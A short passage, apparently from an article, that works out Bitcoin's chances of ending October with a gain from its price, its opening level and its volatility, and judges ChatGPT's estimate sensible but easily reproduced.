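Bitcoin was trading near $80,000 at the time. If it started October near its October 5 price of $86,093, it needed to rise almost 8% in eight days to finish the month with a gain. With 62% annual volatility and no expected gain, the chance was about 20%. If it started at $84,000, the chance was 28%. ChatGPT's answer was sensible, but anyone with the current price, the opening price and an estimate of volatility could have reached a similar figure.
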